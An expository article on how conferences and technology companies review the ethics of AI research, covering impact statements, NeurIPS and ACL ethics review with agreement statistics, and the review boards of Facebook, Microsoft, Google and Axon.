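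The least informative statements could have come from almost any paper. One read in part, "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts", and others repeated almost word for word a sentence that the organizers had suggested for theoretical work. Other statements were more specific. Researchers whose algorithm could plan for thousands of cases at once, far more than a person could manage, warned that it might encourage health programs to replace community health workers with automated calls and texts. A reader who runs such a program could act on that warning. A genetics paper explained that risk scores built mostly from people of European ancestry are less accurate for everyone else and could widen gaps in health.

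Even so, the rule prompted discussion that would otherwise have been missing. Nanayakkara and colleagues point to an earlier study that found almost no discussion of social benefits or harms in influential machine learning papers. They also saw signs that most authors wrote the statement at the end of a project, when it was too late to influence the work. This may have been partly because the organizers announced the rule only months before the deadline.

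### The arguments for and against

While the rule was still new, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) described its possible benefits and risks in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Among the benefits, researchers could warn regulators years before a product exists, because they are often the first to know what a method can do and where it fails. Writing about consequences might also lead some researchers to choose different projects. A large collection of statements would show which risks the field agrees on and which it overlooks.

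Prunkl and colleagues objected that forecasting social effects is hard even for social scientists who specialize in it. Nobody would ask an ethicist to add a paragraph on whether an algorithm is computationally feasible, and asking computer scientists to add one on ethics may suggest that ethics is easy. A short list of risks could also reassure readers who think it is complete.

Some evidence supported the worry about expertise. A British funding agency had once asked nanoscience grant applicants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later told interviewers they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had specialists from other fields on their teams.

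Hecht and colleagues' reply about prediction is somewhat persuasive, because a researcher who is unqualified to predict harms is also unqualified to predict benefits. But that argument supports removing claims about benefits as much as it supports adding warnings about harms.

Authors' incentives are a separate problem that training would not solve. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down risks, and about 39% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry. Academics have their own reasons to make their work sound useful. Prunkl and colleagues suggested explaining the purpose of the rule, publishing good examples, bringing in outside experts and giving prizes, but they thought success was "by no means guaranteed".

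### The switch to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the 2021 chairs had surveyed authors and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors now had to fill in a checklist about responsible research, mostly on matters such as reproducibility. One question was whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could do so anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted toward the page limit. The organizers added a page to compensate, but authors could use it for other material.

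The change addressed a reasonable complaint that an ethics section at the back of a paper looks like an afterthought, but it also made later discussions of impact harder to study. Ashurst and colleagues could extract every 2020 statement automatically because each had its own heading. To find out whether later authors did better, a researcher would have to search whole papers.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers. *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the instructions, says that a paper without one faces rejection before review. But the handbook tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about harms. This removes part of the incentive to keep quiet that the 2020 rule created. It also means authors must submit the checklist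 but can often skip the practices it asks about.

### How the 2026 checklist works

The checklist has 16 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and a short justification. A completed copy appears at the end of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), by Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, who tested how well AI agents plan chemistry experiments in a simulation.

The question on broader impacts is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact, and authors who choose it or "no" must explain why. Under the guidelines, authors should consider the harm that could result if the system works as intended, if it gives wrong results or if someone deliberately misuses it. They needn't mention remote possibilities, such as a general method for training neural networks helping somebody make deepfakes faster. Kuroki and colleagues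 answered "yes" and cited one negative impact, that readers might expect the agents to do as well in a real laboratory as in the simulation. That is a fair warning, though it is closer to a scientific limitation than to a social harm.

The question on ethics boards requires authors to say whether people in the study faced risks, whether the researchers told them about those risks, and whether an IRB or its equivalent approved the work. "N/A" means that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research on human subjects. Kuroki et al. answered "N/A" and explained that two colleagues from their laboratory had scored some of the AI agents' reasoning without pay. The researchers considered formal review unnecessary and did not obtain it.

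Kuroki and colleagues were probably right. By the argument that Kaushik and colleagues made about crowdworkers, the two colleagues were not human subjects, because they provided information about the AI agents and not about themselves. But review boards disagree on this question, and here the researchers settled it alone. Few authors who answer "N/A" are likely to have anything to hide, but the answer records only that they thought review unnecessary. Reviewers learned about the two colleagues because Kuroki and colleagues volunteered the information. A less careful team could have answered "N/A" without mentioning them.

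The conference's code of ethics does require more for research in which people interact directly with the researchers or with a technical system. Authors must follow their institution's review process. If it has none, they can use an informal equivalent, such as asking their peers. This is practical for companies or countries without review boards, but it allows a colleague to stand in for an IRB. The organizers hold themselves to a higher standard, and an IRB reviews and approves every randomized experiment they run on their own reviewing process.

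### ICML's ready-made sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, went back to the separate statement. Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* quotes the rule, whose main wording is almost identical to that of the 2020 NeurIPS call. The statement goes at the end of the paper and doesn't count toward the page limit.

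Authors with little to say could use a sentence written by ICML to declare that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hecht and colleagues had discouraged boilerplate, but this sentence has some merit because a theorist no longer has to invent a social impact, and a reader can see at a glance that the author has opted out. ICML also warned authors to think before using it, since ethics reviewers would see it if somebody later flagged the paper.

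Hullman, who also worked on the study of 300 statements, doubted that a few last-minute sentences could address the subject adequately. She suggested that authors cite existing critical research in their discussion of related work. Researchers already know how to do that and often write that section early. A commenter replied that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper, whether or not the citations were any good.

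### Have the statements improved?

The most recent check, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), examined two music technology conferences and a set of well-known papers on AI-generated music. Its results show how researchers respond to different rules, but they can't show a trend at NeurIPS because it didn't repeat the 2020 studies.

The International Society for Music Information Retrieval offered authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024. Only 37 of the 133 papers included a statement, and the average length was 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS four years earlier. Six of the statements reported only IRB approval, and two more discussed no ethical implications. The other 29, or 22% of all papers, discussed the work's possible effects. Thirteen raised copyright infringement, the most common concern, and only three mentioned the effect on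 the climate.

The other conference, on new musical interfaces, made statements mandatory, and 49 of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI included one. The instructions largely determined what authors wrote about. The organizers had asked for information such as funding sources, conflicts of interest and participants' consent, and most authors supplied only that, often in a single paragraph.

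Barnett and colleagues looked at 25 prominent papers on AI music and found that 13 had an ethics statement of some kind. Twenty of the 25 had at least one industry author, and only two discussed the risk that the system would infringe copyright, although this had been the leading concern at the first conference. One team trained its system on about 50,000 songs taken from Spotify and used its statement to argue that this was legal. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of admitting even the possibility of infringement. Their sample is small and they chose some of the papers themselves, but the pattern matches what Prunkl and colleagues predicted for researchers whose employers have something to lose.

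Barnett and colleagues want conferences to require a full extra page and to publish good examples. They also criticize the NeurIPS checklist as tedious and say it does not reach readers. The second complaint is overstated, because NeurIPS requires the checklist in the final version, although it comes after the references and appendices. EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, began publishing its own checklist with each accepted paper in 2025, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Barnett and colleagues also propose collecting the ethics statement with the abstract, a week before the paper is due. That would discourage authors from writing it in the last hour, but most of them have finished the research by the time the abstract is due.

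## What do conference ethics reviewers do, and how well do they agree?

Authors write impact statements about their own work. Some conferences also recruit ethics reviewers, who are closer to an IRB because they have no part in the research they judge. But they usually see only papers someone else has flagged, and at NeurIPS they cannot reject a paper.

### A flagged paper at NeurIPS

NeurIPS gives each submission to several technical reviewers, and an area chair leads their discussion. On the 2026 review form, a reviewer can report that the paper raises no ethical concerns, or only very minor ones. A reviewer who wants an expert's opinion flags the paper under one or more of eight headings, such as research on human subjects, privacy, or deception. Reviewers use a separate box for clear, major concerns that need no expert. NeurIPS's examples are a paper on making autonomous weapons more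 lethal and one that ignores how others might misuse its method. So ethics reviewers get the doubtful cases, while technical reviewers and area chairs handle the ones they consider obvious.

Area chairs can flag papers for ethics review too. Ethics reviewers are volunteers, and NeurIPS asked those for 2026 to take up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), they confirm or disprove the flagged concerns, look for concerns that nobody flagged, consider whether the authors have done enough about the risks, and suggest further steps.

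Authors can read these anonymous comments and reply to them. The technical reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account, but the main review remains "the sole decision-making process" for accepting papers. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is. NeurIPS says that when this has happened, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

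The process was much smaller in the 2020 pilot. According to the organizers' account, reprinted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), 22 ethics reviewers looked only at flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of these papers and accepted seven on conditions, which for some included removing a problematic dataset. The blog's author worried that it can be hard to distinguish rejecting a paper for a real breach from rejecting it because reviewers dislike its question or results.

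From 2021, ethics reviewers saw every flagged paper, whatever its technical merit, because the organizers wanted all authors to benefit from the advice. In 2023, NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics, which gave reviewers a common standard. The process has become harder to study because ethics reviews of accepted papers, which were public in 2021 like the technical reviews, are now published only if the authors agree.

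### The 2021 results

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest figures. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%, and 250 of these received at least one ethics review. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because the chairs thought the authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. In total, ethics review led to conditions or rejection for nine papers, about 0.1% of submissions.

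The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The gap is weak evidence that flags caused rejections, because some reviewers flagged papers they disliked, for instance over badly presented results. Others flagged plagiarism, which the form had mistakenly listed as an example of an ethical issue.

Ninety-seven percent of the flagged papers had a flag from only one of their reviewers. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found missed papers on surveillance and face generation, and others that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) accepts such misses as a drawback of having a separate ethics committee, with the advantage that only the committee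 needs thorough training.

### Two committees, 882 papers

An experiment that year showed how much depended on who happened to review a paper. NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees, and Bengio and colleagues compared their flags:

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee flagged** | 3 | 20 |
| **First committee did not flag** | 19 | 840 |

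One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, with three in common. If each had chosen papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882). The committees agreed more often than that, but when one flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about one time in seven.

It would be misleading to say that they agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%, because nearly all of that is agreement to leave ordinary papers alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

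kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two committees that flagged papers at random at these rates would agree on 95.03% of them. Observed agreement was 95.58%, so kappa is 0.0055 / 0.0497, or about 0.11. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and researchers often call anything below 0.2 slight agreement.

The kappa estimate is rough because it depends on three papers flagged in common. Kappa would have been 0.02 with one such paper and 0.25 with six. An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about one time in fifty, so the flags probably carried some information.

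This weakens any claim that ethics review deters researchers from doubtful projects, because deterrence requires people to expect to be caught. In 2021, a researcher whose paper troubled one committee could reasonably hope that another would let it through, and even a flagged paper was very unlikely to be rejected on ethical grounds.

The committees may have agreed about the worst papers and flagged others by mistake, more or less at random, which would produce the same table. In that case, a researcher planning something outrageous might still expect trouble. But the keyword search suggests that reviewers also missed fairly obvious cases. They passed papers that used withdrawn datasets, even though the withdrawals were a matter of record.

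### Do ethics reviewers agree with each other?

Ethics reviewers agree with each other better than the people who flag papers do. In 2021, 202 papers had two ethics reviews. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. If the two reviewers were equally likely to find an issue, kappa is about 0.49, which is usually called moderate agreement.

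Ethics reviewers had an easier task, though, since somebody had already pointed them to a possible problem. They disagreed more about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged it. On about 35% of the papers, one reviewer thought they had and the other did not. This is a serious difficulty because the usual remedy in ethics review is to ask for more acknowledgment.

### Did fewer flags mean better research?

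NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of flagged submissions fell from 4.37% in 2022 (474 of 10,858) to 3.77% in 2023 (502 of 13,321). These figures don't support the ethics chairs' conclusion that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The main reason is that the review form changed between the two years.

In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area of concern, and 80 of the 362 flagged papers in the main track had no area named. In 2023 the form required one. The main track's flag rate was 3.5% in 2022, or 2.7% without those 80 papers, and 3.2% in 2023. Some of the 80 reviewers would have named an area if the form had required it, so the comparable 2022 rate is between 2.7% and 3.5%, and we can't tell whether the rate rose or fell in 2023. Most of them probably had no area to name. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues,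 2022) reports that the chairs read 115 such papers by hand and found no apparent issue in 103.

The two reports give different totals for 2022. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the separate track for datasets and benchmarks, while the later report gives 362 and 112. By the later report's figures, the flag rate for datasets fell from 25% to 11%. The drop may only mean that reviewers raised fewer false alarms, since Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent issue in 50 of the 81 papers they counted there.

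A more basic problem with using flag rates to measure progress is that a rate can fall because papers improve or because reviewers get less careful, and it can rise for the opposite reasons. Flags for discrimination and bias in the main track rose from 47 to 122 in the same year, but nobody took this as a sign that research was getting worse.

NeurIPS has not kept up these counts of ethics flags in its main public accounts. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the number of main-track submissions, 21,575, but not the number of flags. At the 2023 main-track rate, there would have been about 690.

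More recent counts exist for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference. ICLR reports that in 2023 its five program chairs went through 190 flagged papers themselves and passed only the harder ones to an ethics committee. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The share of submissions flagged rose less steeply, because the conference also grew quickly.

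### What ethics reviewers ask for

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021, the first year of the checklist, for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The year before, when a statement was compulsory, about 90% of authors had written something substantive. The search may have missed some discussions, although Liu and colleagues read a dozen papers it had passed over and found none.

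They then read a random sample of 231 of the 768. Authors often attributed the problem to people outside their control, such as malicious users (14%) or people who apply a method where it doesn't belong (18%). Some left it to practitioners or future research. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five of the 231 papers had taken steps to address one.

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing something in 6%. They asked authors to identify or discuss an issue in about half, and asked for steps to reduce the harm in 27%.

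Some ethics reviewers asked for changes to the research itself. One told authors to drop an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. Another objected to the use of a withdrawn image collection, and the authors promised to replace it, saying they had used it only because an earlier paper had. In other cases reviewers excused a problem because it was common. One wrote that two questionable image datasets were so well established that their use "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". That is fair to the authors, but if every reviewer reasons this way, the more common a bad practice becomes, the less likely reviewers are to object to it.

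Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews, and every reply accepted at least some of the advice. But the conference checked whether authors had kept their promises only for papers it had accepted conditionally. The public reviews also come mostly from accepted papers, whose authors had the most reason to be agreeable. Authors replied to 31% of all 452 ethics reviews that year.

### The language-processing conferences

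The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main language-processing conferences, and its ethics reviewers have handled a larger share of submissions than those at NeurIPS. At its North American conference, NAACL, reviewers flagged 8% of main-track papers in 2021, nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year. The ethics chairs reported that reviewers flagged 156 papers across all tracks (NAACL, 2021). The chairs removed flags without real justification and sent the remaining 113 papers to two ethics reviewers each, always from a different country than the authors. For the 30 papers not already heading for rejection, the chairs recommended accepting 11, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four.

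NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that the program chairs conditionally accepted seven papers and eventually rejected one of them. The chairs concluded that a conference committee was the wrong body for ethics review, because it sees a study only when the work is finished and has neither the time nor the expertise to judge whether researchers complied with a website's terms of service. They wanted to leave such questions to IRBs and the legal departments of the authors' institutions, with perhaps a standing ACL board for authors who have neither.

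They were right about the timing. But many of the concerns reviewers flag are about long-range effects, which are outside an IRB's remit, so nobody would review those effects if IRBs took over the whole job.

Most ACL conferences now share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. Reviewers must justify flagging a paper for ethics review, but Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that "a huge majority" of flags had no justification, or only one such as "N/A". Many others were raised only because a paper had no ethics section, which is optional. Ethics chairs therefore sort the flags first, and about 4% of submissions go on to a full ethics review, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*. Each of those papers needs only one ethics reviewer, although ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* for the 2025 conference aimed for two where possible.

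*Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), shows that the number of flags left after sorting varies greatly. The association's conferences include ACL, EMNLP and EACL.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Listed as rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 4 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 4 |
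| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | Not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 |

The last column counts both recommendations and decisions. The figure of four for NAACL counts the ethics chairs' recommendations, as does the four for ACL in 2024, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The ten for ACL in 2025 is the most the association lists for any conference, but it may also include recommendations.

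Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, an ethical issue is substantial if the work carries an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This makes reviewing more predictable and protects authors from reviewers with unusual views. But a harmful practice can also pass if enough researchers follow it, and scraping people's posts without asking them is a likely example.

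### Teaching or enforcing

Bengio and colleagues described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and NeurIPS still says the process is not disciplinary or punitive. NAACL's ethics chairs also thought a punitive process would be counterproductive, because few papers are wholly ethical or wholly unethical and the field was still learning.

Others want more pressure on authors. ACL's recommendations suggest that warning authors of possible rejection may deter simple breaches, such as failing to report what annotators were paid. They also state that ordinary reviewers can reject a paper over ethics without waiting for an ethics reviewer. Nishi and colleagues want authors who submit a rejected paper elsewhere to disclose any earlier ethics flags, so that the new reviewers know about them.

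The 2021 figures partly support the organizers, because it would be unfair to punish authors heavily for flags that a second committee would usually not have raised. But the inconsistency is also a problem for teaching, since whether authors get advice depends on which reviewers they happen to draw.

As a partial solution, Bengio and colleagues suggested automatically searching every submission for common problems such as withdrawn datasets. This would treat all papers alike, so a conference could fairly enforce the rules the search covers. It would not help much with questions that require judgment, such as whether researchers were justified in deceiving people, on which ethics reviewers may well disagree.

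## What became of the review boards that technology companies set up?

A company can stop a study at the start because it employs the researchers and pays for the work, whereas conference reviewers see the study only once it is finished. From 2013, several technology companies set up their own panels to vet research or products. Facebook and Microsoft used mainly employees, while Google and Axon, the maker of the Taser, invited outsiders.

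### Facebook's five reviewers

Facebook announced a new review process in October 2014, about three months after the outcry over its emotional contagion study. In *Research at Facebook*, the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, wrote that the company should have considered methods other than an experiment, and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the plan. Studies now needed enhanced review before they began if they concerned a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or deeply personal matters such as emotions. Work with academics also needed further review. The contagion study would have met two of these conditions, since it concerned emotions and involved academics. The rules covered internal work as well as research that Facebook might publish.

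The first panel included senior researchers and people from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. By 2016 Facebook had a standing group of five employees, and *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how projects reached them. An employee proposed a study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine work, such as testing the color of a button, but had to send the group any study of particular populations or personal topics, and could send it anything else. The five weighed the benefits against the risks, often with advice from other experts inside or outside the company. Research began only when all of them agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms.

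On paper, the five members could refuse studies, and in one way their power was stronger than an IRB's, since any one of them could block a study. But they could count benefits to Facebook itself in a study's favor, which an IRB may not do, and they saw only what the research leads sent them. Facebook also still treated signing up for the service as consent to research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s Rules for Experimenting on You*.

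The same article quotes Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, who told a meeting on the ethics of big data, "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired." An IRB always has at least one outsider. According to Benton's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016), the five members of Facebook's board were all employees, and the company declined to identify them.

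Jackman and a colleague, Lauri Kanerva, defended the design in a law review article. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, they argued that companies should develop their own ethical guidelines because existing ones do not always address what industry researchers face. The argument is reasonable up to a point. The Common Rule has little to offer a team that runs thousands of small product tests, and Jackman told the same meeting that a university board would generally exempt much of Facebook's research. But Jackman's 2016 account gives no figures for what the five turned down or changed, which readers would need to judge whether they did their job. A commentator at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) had welcomed the original announcement but could not assess the promise of more review, and the later disclosures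 only partly helped.

### Microsoft's registered board

Microsoft Research started its ethics review program in 2013, the year before the Facebook outcry, according to its *Ethics Review Program & IRB*. The program gives guidance, training and reviews to teams doing academic research with people or their data. In *Disrupting IRB*, the Microsoft privacy manager Janice Tsai (2015) described how the team built the submission system. They surveyed 358 research papers for the methods that web researchers use, then tested the system with 14 users. Since 2017 the program has had an IRB registered with the federal Office for Human Research Protections. Microsoft Research calls it the only one of its kind in the technology industry.

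The program was founded partly for practical reasons. The anthropologist Mary Gray, who co-founded and chairs it, recalled in Research Ethics Reimagined's *Research and AI With Mary L. Gray* that several of the founders felt "we need this to publish". Gray considers this a poor reason to seek review and would rather persuade computer scientists that review improves their data and earns the public's trust. But the need to publish probably helps a review board last, because when journals require a board's approval, researchers have a reason to want one whatever their managers think of it. The program was still operating in 2025.

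Because of the same origin, the board reviews only academic research. An A/B test that nobody intends to publish would apparently fall outside its remit, whereas Facebook's rules at least covered such work in principle. Federal registration adds little scrutiny, because the government inspects few boards. Microsoft's description of the program omits the number of studies refused, so the board's willingness to refuse is as hard to judge as that of Facebook's five reviewers.

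Gray also thinks a separate office should not do all the work. She would like researchers to get ethical advice from colleagues in their own field while designing a study, before they go to the board. Each summer she has watched doctoral interns in computer science look for such guidance, which they often cannot get from their supervisors.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, announced a council of eight outside advisers in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The members included a privacy economist, an Oxford philosopher of digital ethics, a former US deputy secretary of state and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year to discuss matters such as face recognition and fairness. The council was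 to supplement the internal procedures Google already had for applying the AI principles it published in June 2018. Its role was to provide perspectives "to inform our work" (Google, 2019), which gave it no power to refuse anything.

Within a week one invitee had declined to join, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment. On 4 April Google told Vox that it was closing the whole council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Google said the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

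MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected a dozen experts' views on why the council failed. Several blamed Google's choice of members or its secrecy in choosing them. Others thought that a better-chosen council would have failed too. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of any product, and Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said that such a group needs the authority to reject projects. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, pointed out that serving on an ethics board is no one's main job.

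Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had no advice for Google but said its staff should learn that organizing works. The petition did force Google to act within days, but the employees had asked for one member to leave, and Google closed the whole council instead.

### Who reviewed Google's papers

Google also required every paper to pass a publication review before it could be submitted elsewhere. In 2020 the company added another review, under which researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on a "sensitive topic". The Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described it that December from internal web pages, correspondence and interviews with staff, three of whom said that it had begun in June. The topics included face analysis and the sorting of people by race, gender or politics, which an ethics committee might well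 want to see early. They also included the oil industry, China, insurance, and any study of bias in Google's own services.

In at least three cases, officials asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what to show a user next, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding "the real challenges". The draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarization. The published version instead said that the systems can promote accurate information and diverse content, and the authors removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube.
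- Company reviewers asked for a softer account of mistakes made by Google Translate. The final paper mentioned only that the researchers had reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations.
- Researchers found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they published the finding but cut a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law.

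The third case is the least troubling, because readers still learned what the model could do and lawyers could work out the rest. The first is the worst, because the published paper gave readers nearly the opposite impression from the draft. Three papers cannot show how common such edits were. Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year. But the review let the company's lawyers and publicists control what its scientists could say about harm from its products. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked papers for reasons unrelated to their quality. Google declined to comment on the report.

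### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for showing that face analysis software made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on white men. In 2020 the two and several colleagues inside and outside the company wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a survey of the risks of large language models, including bias and the energy used to train them. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

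Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October, and the company approved it the next day, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher*. In November managers told her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. The two sides dispute what happened next. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints in full the emails in which each side gave colleagues its version.

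Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. A team from several departments then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research on making them more efficient, and it discussed bias but not recent work on reducing it. He also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told who had been consulted and exactly what they had said, and that Google would not meet them and had accepted her resignation.

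Gebru wrote that she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, sent a draft to more than 30 researchers, and in two months heard only requests for updates from those staff. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not know who had written them. She sent a detailed reply, and the company repeated its order. She denied that she had resigned. By her account, reported by MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate a last date after her vacation, and Google cut off her email before she returned.

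Whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her depends on how one reads her offer to leave if certain conditions were not met. The review is easier to judge, because the two accounts agree on most of what matters. Google had approved the paper before a second group rejected it, and the authors did not know who was in that group. A group of Google employees called Google Walkout for Real Change disputed the two-week rule, citing data on earlier internal reviews. Dean's criticisms may have been fair, but the usual remedy for missing references is to add them, and Google has not explained why it asked for a retraction instead. Gebru had no right to written reasons or a chance to reply, both of which an IRB must give a researcher whose study it rejects.

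The paper was still presented in 2021 at FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computing systems, according to *Stochastic Parrots*, a University of Washington page kept by the paper's co-author Emily Bender. Google later fired Mitchell too and reorganized its responsible AI department, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023). Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" process.

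### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, had an AI ethics board that worked for about four years before it fell apart. Its 12 members were academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. They could only advise, though the company had agreed to consult them.

For a while Axon took the board's advice on important matters. In 2019 the board reported that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon kept it out of its products. The chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", in a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). The board also contributed to Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data.

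The board then spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. Under the version it saw, police would test the drones only where one might save an officer from using a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even this pilot. Because it knew Axon might go ahead anyway, it also specified the controls a pilot would need. Days later a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered that use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce it without consulting the board (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

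Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. They wrote in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that they had now "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon halted its Taser drone project the same day. According to *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022), Smith said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation, and he regretted that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

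Axon halted the project but did not cancel it. By April 2023 the company was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term possibility, and that July it bought a Belgian maker of drones for military and police use. By then it had replaced the board with an advisory council on ethics and equity. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website and that the new council had published none there.

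The decision on face recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare the faces of people near an officer with a list of more than 6,000 people in police records. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch.

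### What insiders know and what they risk

The people who resigned from Axon's board made a good case for having boards inside companies. Serving on the board had shown them what a maker of police technology was "thinking about producing in the future", so they could warn the public and lawmakers before the products went on sale. No IRB or conference had that information. Facebook's five reviewers also saw a study while its designers could still change it, whereas outsiders learned of the contagion experiment more than two years after it ended.

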